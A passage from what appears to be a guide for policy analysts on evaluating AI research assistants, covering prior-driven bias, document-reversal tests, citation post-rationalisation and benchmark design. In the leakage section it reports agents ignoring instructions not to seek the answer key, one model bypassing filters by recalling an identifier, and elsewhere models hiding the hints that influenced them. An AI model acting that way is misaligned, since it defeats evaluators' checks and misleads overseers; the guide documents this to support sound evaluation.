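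The other 14 cases were yes-or-no questions whose correct answer was always "no". The models scored 98.7% on them, but answering "no" every time would have scored 100%. None of the 26 directional questions had "no significant change" as its correct answer, so the test could not show whether the models tend to predict effects where none exist.

Models also differ widely, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.2 scored about 94% on directional questions whether or not the result was counter-intuitive, whereas GPT-4.1 scored 43% on the counter-intuitive ones. Which results count as counter-intuitive is also debatable. One person classified the cases, and when three annotators predicted the results without seeing the answers, their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.32.

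Some of the answers are also disputed. The answer key lists right-to-carry laws as increasing violent crime. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) reports supportive evidence that "shall-issue" laws, which require officials to give a permit to anyone who qualifies, increase firearm violence. That finding is consistent with the key, but He acknowledges that researchers still debate the effect on violent crime. A model's prediction of no significant change might therefore reflect the other side of that debate rather than the model's intuition.

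Taking the majority answer from the ten repetitions raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, so the errors were stable. An analyst who wants to measure a lean therefore needs more questions, because repeating the same ones adds little.

### Build a balanced question set

An analyst can build a small test to measure how a particular assistant leans on a particular policy, since published tests cannot show this. She starts by collecting about 36 findings on her topic from good systematic reviews and large, well-run studies. They should include 12 where the policy helped, 12 where it did harm and 12 where it made no detectable difference. In each of the first two groups, half the outcomes should rise and half should fall. Otherwise, she can't distinguish a bias toward expecting policies to work from a bias toward answering "increase".

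These invented findings about cash transfers illustrate the mix.

| Result | Sign | Verdict on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers raised school enrolment | Increase | Favourable |
| Transfers reduced child labour | Decrease | Favourable |
| Transfers raised local food prices | Increase | Unfavourable |
| Transfers reduced the attendance of siblings who did not qualify | Decrease | Unfavourable |
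| Transfers changed test scores by between −0.03 and 0.04 standard deviations | No detectable effect | Neither |

The null results need narrow margins of error. Large trials that measured many outcomes are a good place to find them. If the topic divides people politically, the analyst can also ask two colleagues with different views to write down the sign they expect before either sees the results or any model's answers. Some findings should be newer than the training data, so that the model can't answer from memory.

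She then asks each question in a new session with search switched off. The question should describe the setting, leave out the study's title, and ask what effect the policy had, with "no detectable effect" among the possible answers. She should fix the list of questions before she sees any answers, or she may be tempted to drop those that don't fit a pattern.

Suppose the model answers as follows.

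| Actual result | Correct | Wrongly favourable | Wrongly unfavourable | Wrongly "no effect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 favourable | 11 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 12 unfavourable | 6 | 4 | – | 2 |
| 12 with no effect | 3 | 8 | 1 | – |

The measures from the ideology study also work here, with "favourable" and "unfavourable" in place of the two political sides. The accuracy gap is 92% − 50%, or 42 points. Of the 16 errors, 12 are too favourable and 1 is too unfavourable, so the directional error score is 100 × (12 − 1) ÷ 16, or 69. The null results are especially informative because errors on them can be in either direction. Eight of the nine errors on null results are too favourable to the policy.

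With so few questions, the analyst also needs suitable margins of error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model gets 12 out of 12 right, for example, that formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, which *CogniLoad* (2025) uses, avoids this problem:

interval = (p + z²/(2n) ± z × √((p(1 − p) + z²/(4n)) ÷ n)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

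Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 12 correct answers out of 12, the interval runs from 76% to 100%. In the example, it runs from 65% to 99% for the favourable results and from 25% to 75% for the unfavourable ones. A set this size can therefore reveal a large lean but cannot measure it precisely. She would need about 160 questions on each side just to bring the margin of error down to 10.5 points, the size of the gap in the ideology study.

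A closed-book "yes" from this model is also weak evidence that a policy works. The model answered "yes" in 11 of the 12 cases where the policy helped and in 8 of the 12 where it had no effect, so a "yes" is only about 1.4 times as likely when the policy works as when it does nothing. If the same assistant then writes a favourable synthesis, the analyst should search for null results by hand and read the main studies before relying on it. An unfavourable synthesis would be less likely to come from the model's prior, though it could still be wrong for other reasons. To find out whether the lean affected the synthesis, she has to change the documents and see whether the conclusion changes.

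## Testing whether the documents determined the conclusion

An assistant that tends to conclude that cash transfers work may still have based a favourable synthesis on the studies. To find out, the analyst supplies the documents herself, changes them, and checks whether the conclusion changes. If the assistant writes "Cash transfers raise girls' attendance (Study A)", she can ask three separate questions about that sentence.

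| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | Compare it with the best evidence from any source |
| Does Study A support it? | Read Study A |
| Did Study A produce it? | Change Study A and ask again |

Checking a citation answers only the second question. A model whose prior favored the conclusion that transfers work could write the sentence first, then cite Study A because its finding matches. The claim might be true and the citation accurate, but the conclusion would be prior-driven, since the model would have written the same thing if Study A had found no effect. This matters even when the claim is true, because such a model is only as reliable as its prior, which may be wrong about the next policy even though the citations will look just as good.

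### Citations added after the fact

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this habit post-rationalisation. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved passages.) They tested one model, Command R+, on questions that Wikipedia can answer. After the model had answered with citations, they copied a few words of its answer into a different document and asked again. The model cited that document for the same statement 57% of the time when the document was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time when it was random.

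Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. When the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. The model switched its citation in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall.

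Khan and Bhuyan also ran the test without the added words. This control was important for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these documents somewhere in its answer 100% of the time without the added words and 79% to 90% of the time with them. Without the control, a reader would have wrongly attributed the high citation rate to the added words.

Moving a citation with a few words shows that the model matches words when it cites, but not that its answer came from memory. The model could have read the right passage and then attached the wrong label. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that whether it cited a document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. They suggest that this process can run in parallel with the one that produces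 the answer.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models took their answers from the retrieved passages or from memory. They replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages. A model that gave the false fact had used the passages, and a model that gave the original had used its memory. Six open models answered from memory for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the test could classify. The rate rose with size within one model family, although the largest model was still small by current standards. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as to claims they took from the passages.

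Abbas and colleagues also tried software that checks whether a passage supports a claim. It did no better than chance at identifying claims the model had made from memory. They attribute this to the nature of support checks, but the software must also have been poor at comparing numbers, because the altered passages no longer contained the original dates, which a person would have noticed. But in ordinary use, the passage and the model's memory usually agree, and then even a careful reader can't tell which one the claim came from.

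An assistant may also favour sources that agree with it. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), GPT-5.1 supplied citations at points in papers where human authors had cited something. About 10% of its citations contrasted with the text, compared with 33% of the human ones. The 33% is not a natural rate, because the researchers chose the human citations so that a third were contrasting. Live web search made no real difference to GPT-5.1's rate.

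### When memory and documents disagree

Models used to stick with their remembered answers fairly often when a document contradicted them. In *ClashEval* (2024), when the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, both followed it about 90% of the time.

Newer models almost always follow a single document, at least on trivia. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 simple questions, such as who directed a film, each with one sentence stating a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the models had first answered from memory in the same conversation, the rates fell to 85% and 84%, and to about 71% for well-known facts. An analyst who wants the model's answer from memory should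 therefore get it in a separate session from the one where she supplies the studies, because answering first may make the model more resistant to them.

The instruction had an even larger effect. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the document every time. When told to use their own knowledge, the three commercial models followed the document 6% to 12% of the time, and the two open models did so 51% and 71% of the time.

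These results are only partly reassuring for policy work. One sentence settles who directed a film, but a synthesis has to weigh several studies, so a model's prior beliefs have more chances to influence the answer through emphasis and wording. In EconCausal, for instance, about half of the models' predictions stayed the same after the researchers changed the sign of the source finding.

Giving a model more documents may not correct the direction of its conclusions. TruMed is a dataset of medical syntheses by 19 models, based on 250 systematic reviews and three input conditions. The title of the accompanying 2025 paper states that more context fixes factual errors but not errors of direction, such as reporting a benefit where the review found none. The dataset has 8,531 syntheses, but one for every combination of review, model and condition would make 14,250, so the comparison between conditions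 may depend on which ones are missing. The title also gives no effect sizes, so it is a reason to test for directional errors but doesn't show how common they are.

If the finding holds, the model's prior expectations could explain it. A model could copy every sample size correctly from the extra text and still produce a conclusion biased towards those expectations. But vote counting would produce the same pattern, and only changing the documents can distinguish the two explanations.

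*Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) reports a related pattern in answers to patients' questions about a medical procedure. As the researchers supplied more context, the average error rate of seven models fell from 68% to 55%. But adding the full procedure made 35 answers jump ahead to a step the patient had not yet reached, and stopped only 7 from doing so. The extra text described what normally happens next, and the models seem to have treated those steps as already done.

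### Seven tests, in order

The analyst can start with the cheapest test and stop when she knows enough for the decision at hand.

| Test | What she does | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closed-book answer | Asks the question without documents or search | Which claims the model would have made anyway | Whether it also used the documents |
| 2. Removal | Deletes the study the conclusion mainly depends on | That the study mattered, if the conclusion changes | That it didn't matter, if the conclusion stays the same |
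| 3. Reversal | Changes the finding to its opposite in a copy of the study | Whether the conclusion follows the reported result | Whether the assistant was right to follow it |
| 4. Name swap | Exchanges the authors and journals of two studies | Whether reputation changed a study's weight | How much weight reputation deserves |
| 5. Shuffled order | Supplies the same documents in several orders | Whether position changed the conclusion | Whether a stable conclusion came from the documents |
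| 6. Leading questions | Asks why transfers work, then why they fail | How far the user's wording moves the conclusion | Which version is right |
| 7. Passage request | Asks for the exact passage behind each causal step | Which steps have no source | Whether the passages produced the steps |

Each run needs a new session with search switched off, or the assistant may find the original study online. She also needs a control, as Khan and Bhuyan's test showed, because an assistant's answers can vary even when nothing has changed:

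effect of the change = share of runs with a different conclusion after the change − share with a different conclusion without it

Suppose the assistant first concludes that transfers raise attendance. She repeats the question ten times with the original documents and gets a conclusion different from the first one twice. With the reversed study, she gets a different conclusion seven times out of ten. Reversing the study therefore raises the rate of different conclusions from 20% to 70%, an effect of 50 percentage points.

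Removing a study to see whether the conclusion changes is a weak test because the assistant can reach the same conclusion from another study or from memory. Abbas and colleagues measured how well the effect of removing a passage identified claims that came from memory. The scores were between 0.54 and 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before removing a study, the analyst should at least remove its working-paper version and any review that includes it.

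Reversal is the most informative test, but it requires careful editing. Abbas and colleagues first changed dates in the text of passages but forgot the titles, so a model could read the original date in a heading and appear to be using its memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. A policy evaluation may state its main result in the title, abstract, tables, figures and discussion, and the analyst has to change it everywhere it appears.

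The new result must also be believable, because a model may be more likely to answer from memory when the altered figure is far from the true one. In Abbas and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 5% of the time when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and 16% when it was more than a century off. If a trial found a rise of 6 percentage points, a fall of 6 is a better reversal than a fall of 60. The analyst should mark each altered copy in its file name and delete it after the test, so that no colleague mistakes it for evidence.

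In test 4, a famous name can make the assistant trust a study more or recall the study's real result. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) helps with the first problem by combining every type of source with every type of evidence and asking about each combination ten times. The analyst can do this on a small scale by presenting a strong study and a weak study, each under both a famous and an unknown name. Invented studies avoid the second problem because the assistant can't recall their results.

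For the order test, all documents should have the same layout. In one example from *CITECHOICE* (2026), an AI search system never cited a document when it was written in plain prose but did cite it when it had a structured format, whether it ranked above or below a competing document. If the analyst moves a neatly formatted report to the top of the list, she won't know whether the position or the formatting made the difference.

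### Count only the claims that could have come out differently

Suppose the analyst has 40 causal claims and a closed-book answer for each. The documents agree with that answer for 30 claims and disagree for the other 10.

| Documents and closed-book answer | Claims | Final answer matches the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 30 | 30 |
| Disagree | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 36 |

The assistant matches the documents on 90% of the claims, but an assistant that never opened them would have scored 75%. On 30 claims, the documents support the answer the assistant would have given without them, so a match can't show whether it used them. On the other 10, it matched the documents 6 times, or 60%, and with so few claims the Wilson interval runs from 31% to 83%.

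The 30 uninformative claims did not necessarily come from the model's prior knowledge. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could have made without any documents. When they changed the passages, the model's output matched the new version in 191 of those cases. A model can therefore rely on the documents even when it could have made the same claim without them.

The analyst can make more claims informative by reversing the findings in the documents behind them. Suppose she does this for 20 of the 30 claims, and the assistant follows the documents for 15 of those and for 6 of the other 10. The total is 21 out of 30, or 70%, with an interval from 52% to 83%. She should also report the altered and unaltered documents separately, in case the assistant found the altered ones less believable. She should then read the answers that did not follow the documents. If the assistant kept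 its closed-book answer because the study had lost half its sample, she can check that judgement. If it cited the study as support for that answer, it misreported the evidence.

### What the assistant's own explanation is worth

An assistant asked why it reached its conclusion may leave out something that influenced it, so its explanation is not a reliable substitute for these tests. Researchers have tested such explanations by putting a hint in the prompt and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises work from 2023 to 2026, including a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

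Many current models write out hidden reasoning before their visible answer, and the two can differ. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), an earlier test of 12 open reasoning models found words acknowledging the hint in 87.5% of the hidden reasoning but only 28.6% of the visible answers. Keyword counts are crude because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it. The paper's own classification found that in 55.4% of the cases where the hint had influenced a model, the model acknowledged it only in the hidden reasoning. An analyst who sees only the final answer would miss these acknowledgments.

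*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test by Cornish and Rogers in which the model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern extends to policy questions, an assistant would be least likely to mention a prior expectation that agreed with its answer.

Stated reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't reach the answer without it, as two of the 2025 papers in the *Legibility is Not Interpretability* summary found. A table of effects that feeds into a calculation is therefore better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. The analyst can change one number in the table and see whether the conclusion changes.

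The passage request is still useful for finding claims with no source. Because a model can invent a quotation, she should search the document for the exact words and read the sentences around them. A checklist may help. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists to assess AI answers about their own papers. A structured list of errors seemed to help the scientists notice faulty citations and subtle fabrications they had overlooked, although the study had no comparison group.

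### Why an assistant should not always follow the documents

An assistant that followed every document would score 100% on the reversal test and still be a poor reviewer. If ten good trials found that transfers raise attendance and one small survey found the opposite, a competent reviewer would report the survey and question it.

Models can give confident answers based on evidence they should question. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions from MedEvidence and replaced the real treatment in each question and its trials with, for example, a made-up word, a bowling ball or mustard gas. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly accepted the altered evidence and answered confidently. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, the replacements raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every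 model. The questions asked what "these studies" showed, so the models were partly following instructions, but a human reviewer would still have added a warning.

Models may also weigh studies by the wrong features. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), four models gave more weight to sources that used the language of sound methods, but treated impossible statistics almost the same as valid ones. Letting the models reason before answering did not fix this.

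Bayesian updating is a rule for how far new evidence should change a belief:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this result if the claim is true ÷ chance of this result if it is false)

Suppose good earlier trials justify 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, that transfers raise attendance. A weak new study then reports a fall. Because it is small and poorly controlled, it would report a fall 20% of the time even if transfers raise attendance, and 40% of the time if they don't. The ratio of these chances is 0.5, so the odds become 4.5 to 1 and confidence falls to 82%. A strong study would report a fall only 2% of the time if transfers raise attendance and the same 40% of the time if they don't, a ratio of 0.05.

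| New evidence of a fall | Ratio | Confidence that transfers raise attendance |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| One weak study | 0.5 | 82% |
| Three independent weak studies | 0.125 | 53% |
| One strong study | 0.05 | 31% |

An assistant has overreacted if it concludes "transfers reduce attendance" from the one weak study, and it has ignored the strong study if it is still 90% confident after reading it.

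The same logic applies to effect sizes, with weights from the pooling formula. If earlier trials give an estimate of 4 points with a standard error of 1, and the weak study gives −4 with a standard error of 4, the weights are 1 and 0.0625. The updated estimate is (1 × 4 − 0.0625 × 4) ÷ 1.0625, or about 3.5 points. A serious risk of bias would reduce the weak study's influence further.

This calculation requires a prior based on evidence that someone can name. A language model's prior may reflect publicity more than evidence. It may also come from the same studies that the analyst supplies, so updating on them would count them twice. Ten trials that the model can list might therefore be a good reason to discount a study, but the model's confidence is not.

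The analyst can avoid much of the confusion by asking for two answers. The first should state what the supplied studies show on their own, and it should change when she reverses their findings. The second should state what is probably true given all the evidence, and name any outside evidence it relies on. Reversing one weak study should barely change the second answer.

### When a mechanism is evidence

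A conclusion can sound better supported than it is when it comes with a plausible mechanism, such as the earlier claim that transfers work by reducing girls' housework. When one model in Mo and colleagues' test had to explain how a SIM card could be a medical treatment, its answer was that the term might mean "a type of flat, possibly absorbable or minimal space-occupying material".

A mechanism is evidence when researchers have measured the steps. Each of the two links in the housework story needs its own identification strategy. If both effects are roughly proportional, the analyst can also check whether the mechanism is large enough:

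effect through housework = change in hours of housework × effect of one hour on attendance

Suppose transfers reduce housework by 20 minutes a day, and each hour less of housework raises attendance by 3 percentage points. The reduction in housework then accounts for a 1-point rise in attendance. If transfers raised attendance by 6 points in total, the other 5 points came from something else.

Researchers can also test a mechanism by checking a prediction that could turn out to be false. If transfers work by covering school fees, they should have little effect where school is free. A study that finds a rise of 7 points in districts with fees and 1 point in districts without them supports the fee explanation, provided the districts are otherwise similar. The prediction is more convincing if the researchers wrote it down before they saw the results.

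A story that would fit either result equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change anyone's confidence. The analyst can test for this by giving the assistant the study with its result reversed and asking for an explanation. It may reply that transfers reduce attendance because families use the money to open small shops and keep their daughters at home to run them. If that sounds as convincing as the original story and neither has a source, she should leave both out of the briefing.

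## Designing an evaluation of a research assistant

The checks so far apply to one synthesis at a time. A ministry that wants its analysts to use an assistant every week also needs to know how often the assistant gets things wrong. It can find out by running the assistant on many questions whose answers it already has. Such an evaluation has nine steps:

1. Define the use and the errors that matter.
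2. Choose the questions.
3. Choose the answer key.
4. Block leakage, so that the assistant can't look up the answers.
5. Fix the scoring.
6. Validate the judge, if a language model does the scoring.
7. Set the sample size and the pass mark.
8. Repeat the runs.
9. Report everything.

The fullest published example is SciConBench, a benchmark of over 9,000 questions that Jung, Diniz and colleagues released in June 2026 in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* The questions cover medicine and public health, but a policy team can copy most of the benchmark's design and learn from its weak points.

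### What RAISE asks of people who build and test tools

RAISE exists partly because good evaluations were rare. Cochrane's *A global challenge and introducing RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis)* describes how the group set out to advise reviewers on which tool to use and when, but found too little evidence to do so.

According to Thomas and Hair's summary of the second RAISE paper, testers should use data from the context in which people will use the tool, and keep evaluation data separate from the data used to develop prompts. They should check whether answers are stable and whether the model makes things up. If a tool performs several stages of a review, they should evaluate each separately. Under RAISE, developers should disclose where their tool works best, its limitations and their own interests, and keep monitoring it after release.

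In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz turn the third RAISE paper into questions for people choosing a tool. They suggest considering not using a tool if nobody has published a validation in a relevant context, if the only performance claims come from the developer, if users cannot audit the outputs, or if the developer doesn't answer questions. A tool with promising but incomplete evidence can still be acceptable with extra monitoring.

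Testing each stage separately matters for research assistants because evaluators can't tell from a poor final answer where the process failed. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of their agents at work and found problems with the synthesis in 18 and with finding or selecting sources in 6. A ministry can separate these two kinds of problem by running some questions twice, once with open search and once with the right studies supplied, as Polzak and colleagues did in MedEvidence.

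### Define the use and the errors that matter

Suppose a ministry's social policy unit wants an assistant to draft two-page briefings on whether programmes work, and an analyst will read each draft before it goes to an official. Before the unit sees any output, it should write down which errors could change a decision.

| Error | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | "Transfers reduce attendance", when the evidence shows a rise | The official cancels a programme that works |
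| Overstated certainty | "Raise" instead of "may raise" | The official skips the pilot |
| Scope too broad | "Children", when the studies covered girls aged 11 to 16 | The programme expands to a group nobody has studied |
| Omitted null finding | No mention that test scores did not change | The official expects benefits that don't arrive |

A score is of little use to the ministry if it gives a misspelled author's name the same weight as an effect reported with the wrong sign.

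### Choose the questions and lock them away

Jung and colleagues had a GPT-5 model rewrite the stated objectives of each Cochrane review as a question. Two medical students checked 100 of the questions and judged 92% faithful to the review and 96% clear and answerable. One failure came from a review of stem cell injections for arthritic knees, whose objectives also included keeping its evidence up to date. The model included that aim in the question, which was therefore partly about how a regularly updated review could help.

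Questions written this way are more precise than most real requests. The ministry should therefore take its questions from requests that officials made over the past two years, and test the assistant on both the original wording and a precise version. It should include many questions whose right answer is "no detectable effect" or "nobody knows yet", since models have often done badly on those.

The unit can use about ten questions to develop its prompts. It should set the rest aside until the prompts are final, because trying many prompts on the test questions will inflate the score. Suppose 20 prompts are all truly 80% accurate and the unit tries each on 60 questions. If the results vary independently, the best one will score about 90% by luck. The inflation is smaller when the prompts tend to get the same questions wrong.

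Published evaluations almost never mention locking the test set before refining the prompts. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies covering 440 tests of language models on review tasks. In 99.8% of the tests (all but one), the researchers did not report this step, though some may have taken it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the studies averaged 0.12 for reporting their protocol and 0.30 for reporting details of the model. Even so, the researchers described the models as ready for practical use in 47.5% of the tests, nearly always with qualifications.

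### Choose the answer key

A systematic review makes a good answer key, or reference review, if it is sound, recent and close to the question. Jung and colleagues used Cochrane reviewers' conclusions as their key. They cite earlier research showing that most Cochrane reviews keep the same conclusions when updated, so an older key is a fairly small problem there. This may not hold for fast-moving policy topics.

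Policy teams have fewer reviews to choose from. Campbell reviews are the natural place to start, once the team has checked their quality. If two good reviews disagree, using one as the answer key penalises an assistant for agreeing with the other. Suppose one review concludes that transfers probably raise attendance and another concludes that the effect is uncertain. The team should first look for the reason, such as a later search date or stricter rules on study design, and narrow the question if that removes the disagreement. Otherwise, the team can accept either conclusion, mark "transfers reduce attendance" as wrong, and award a separate mark for telling the reader that the reviews disagree.

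When no adequate review exists, the team has several substitutes.

| Substitute | What it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts write a short answer from an agreed list of studies | Synthesis on topics with few good studies | The list may be incomplete |
| Invented studies with a known combined effect | Sign, weighting and certainty | It does not test the search |
| Policy briefs by a study's own authors | Turning one paper into advice | No conflicting studies to weigh |
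| Blind votes between two answers | Which assistant experts prefer | Both answers may be wrong |
| A documented process | Whether someone can audit the work | A careful record can still end in a wrong answer |

The two experts should work separately and finish before they see any AI output. A third can settle their disagreements. The team should record how often the first two disagreed, because an assistant can't be expected to match the answer key more closely than the experts matched each other. Document-change tests, such as reversing a study's finding, don't require an outside answer key, but they measure whether the assistant uses its sources, not whether its conclusion is true.

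In *Sci2Pol*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, Sci2Pol-Bench, from 85 scientific papers whose authors had also published a brief for policymakers, mostly on energy, climate and cities. Its 18 tasks follow the stages of writing a brief, from choosing the next sentence in a passage to drafting the whole brief and checking claims against the paper. Wu and colleagues tested 13 models and found that standard measures of textual similarity failed to capture the quality of a brief, so they used an LLM judge for the writing tasks. In examples that experts reviewed, models invented numbers and causal statements that were not in the paper.

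Sci2Pol-Bench is useful for testing how a model describes one study to officials. It doesn't test whether a model combines studies well, because each brief covers a single paper. Its reference briefs also have two weaknesses. OpenAI's o3 wrote two sections of the reference brief in 20 of the 85 pairs. The human authors were summarising their own research, so a model that copies their overstatements may score better than one that corrects them.

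Blind voting doesn't require an answer key. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, ran SciArena, a platform where researchers asked a question about the scientific literature, saw answers from two unnamed models, and picked the better one, called a tie, or rejected both. 1,693 users cast 3,919 votes, and o3 finished ahead of newer systems such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The votes are good evidence of what researchers find useful, but a voter who doesn't know that a trial exists won't mark an answer down for leaving it out.

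In AJMC's *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026), Lizheng Shi, a professor at Tulane University, suggests judging the process instead. He argues that people already tolerate some error when humans do all the work, and that a transparent, well-documented process can reasonably serve as the gold standard. Documentation makes errors easier to find, but it has the same limit as PRISMA, so a policy unit should combine this approach with at least some questions with known answers.

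### Block leakage

Leakage occurs when a system gets the answer without doing the work the test is supposed to measure. Flemyng and Lenkewitz compare two medical students. Kai scored 95% in the final exam after seeing a leaked copy, and Ren scored 68% without seeing one, so Ren's score is the better guide to what the student knows.

A model can learn the answer from its training data or find it while searching. To limit leakage through training, Jung and colleagues first tested models only on the 268 reviews published after January 2025, when the most recent model's training data ended. They also built a clean room to limit leakage through searches. It is a set of search tools that remove the answer before the model sees the results.

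The agents could search Google, search academic papers and open web pages. The filters removed:

- search results from the website of the Cochrane review database;
- search results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their own title;
- search results published after the review;
- web pages that contained "Cochrane" or the review's title anywhere in the text.

Jung reports in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that instructions not to use the Cochrane articles did not stop agents from searching for them. DeepSeek V4 Pro got round an early version of the filters by supplying a review's permanent identifier from memory and using it to request the text from a medical database. The researchers then closed that route.

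Jung and colleagues checked 150 tool outputs by hand, half of them blocked and half not. About 93% of the blocked outputs contained leaks, and the filters caught every copy of the reference reviews and 97% of the leaks in the sample. That 97% is probably too high for real runs, where far more outputs pass through the filters than in this sample. The published figures imply that one of the 25 unblocked web pages leaked. If 4% of such pages leak, an agent that opens eight of them has a 28% chance (1 − 0.96⁸) of seeing at least one leak. A single page is very weak evidence for that rate, but it is a good reason to read the logs as well as install filters.

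The filters may also remove legitimate evidence. A trial report that mentions an earlier Cochrane review in its introduction contains the forbidden word, and 3 of the 25 blocked web pages were harmless. The date filter, by contrast, can let in too much. For one Cochrane review, on insomnia in people with cancer, the reviewers searched in April 2025 and published at the end of October. An agent could use studies from the months between, which the reviewers never saw, and lose marks for a better-informed answer. The cut-off should be the date of the reviewers' last search.

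A policy team needs to block more kinds of page, because ministries, charities and news sites often repeat a review's conclusion without its title. The team can search the logs for the review's author names, main estimate and a few distinctive phrases. The team should also run the assistant without the filters to measure how useful it is in everyday work, since the filtered score measures how well it can work when no review exists.

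### Fix the scoring

Jung and colleagues use language models to split each conclusion into atomic facts, statements that each contain one piece of information. For example, "Transfers raise attendance but do not change test scores" becomes two facts. The models also rewrite each fact so that it makes sense alone, and drop repeated or irrelevant ones. Two doctors checked 469 facts and judged about 96% of them faithful to the original sentence.

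An LLM judge then marks each of the assistant's facts as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or neither. It also marks whether the assistant's text covers each fact in the reviewers' conclusion.

precision = share of facts supported × (1 − share of facts contradicted)

recall = share of the reviewers' facts that the assistant covers

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an assistant's synthesis on cash transfers contains ten facts. The review supports six, contradicts one and doesn't address the other three. Precision is the share supported times the share not contradicted, 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. If the synthesis covers half of the reviewers' facts, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.52.

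The score is 0.52 whether the contradicted fact is the date of a pilot or the claim that transfers reduce attendance. If the assistant had written another unsupported detail instead of the reversed finding, precision would be 0.6 and F1 about 0.55. Reversing the main result therefore lowers the score by about 0.03, although it is the error most likely to mislead an official.

True facts can also count against the assistant. If sound trials outside the review support two of the three unaddressed facts, correcting for this raises precision to 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9) and F1 to 0.59. SciConBench makes the problem worse because its judge receives only the review's abstract and plain-language summary, so a fact that appears only in the body of the review can count as unsupported.

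A policy team can keep F1 as a rough summary but should base its decision on separate scores for the four errors it defined at the start. To get these scores, the team can match the assistant's claim records to the findings in the key and count the errors of each type. In this constructed evaluation, 100 claims match a finding.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Claims with the wrong sign ÷ matched claims | 3 ÷ 100 = 3% |
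| Certainty | Claims worded at least one level too strongly ÷ matched claims | 22 ÷ 100 = 22% |
| Scope | Claims that extend to people, places or outcomes outside the key ÷ matched claims | 15 ÷ 100 = 15% |
| Omitted null findings | Null or uncertain findings left out ÷ all such findings in the key | 24 ÷ 40 = 60% |

The last score needs a comparison because a short briefing has to omit some findings. If the assistant omitted only 20 of the 80 favourable findings (25%), the gap of 35 percentage points shows that it omits disappointing findings more often than favourable ones, a difference that overall recall would not reveal.

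Two cases from SciConBench show errors that separate scores for sign and certainty would catch. OpenAI's o3 deep research made an error of sign about surgery for bleeding in the brain. It wrote that large trials and meta-analyses found no statistically significant improvement in survival or recovery, but the Cochrane reviewers had concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve both. Gemini 3 Pro made an error of certainty about the DASH diet, which aims to lower blood pressure. It described "high-quality evidence" that the diet prevents heart disease, although the reviewers had rated the evidence low to very low.

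### Validate the judge

An LLM judge makes large evaluations practical. In SciConBench, it took about two seconds per fact, compared with six minutes for a doctor. A team needs to compare the judge's marks with those of subject experts before trusting it.

Two doctors marked 129 facts for precision and 119 for recall without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. A third doctor settled their disagreements. Jung and colleagues then tried three models as judges and chose GPT-5.4 mini.

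| Task | Doctors with each other | Judge with doctors, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (supported, contradicted or neither) | 69%, kappa 0.52 | 70%, kappa 0.51 |
| Recall (covered or not) | 83%, kappa 0.66 | 85%, kappa 0.70 |

The judge's marks agreed with the doctors' about as well as the doctors' marks agreed with each other, so using the judge is reasonable. But agreement between the experts was 69%, so many individual marks are debatable. Random disagreement mostly makes differences between assistants harder to detect. Systematic error is more dangerous because it can favour one assistant's style. For example, the judge sometimes failed to match different medical terms for the same condition, so an assistant that paraphrases freely could lose marks. In policy research, a judge could similarly fail to match "social assistance payments" with "cash transfers".

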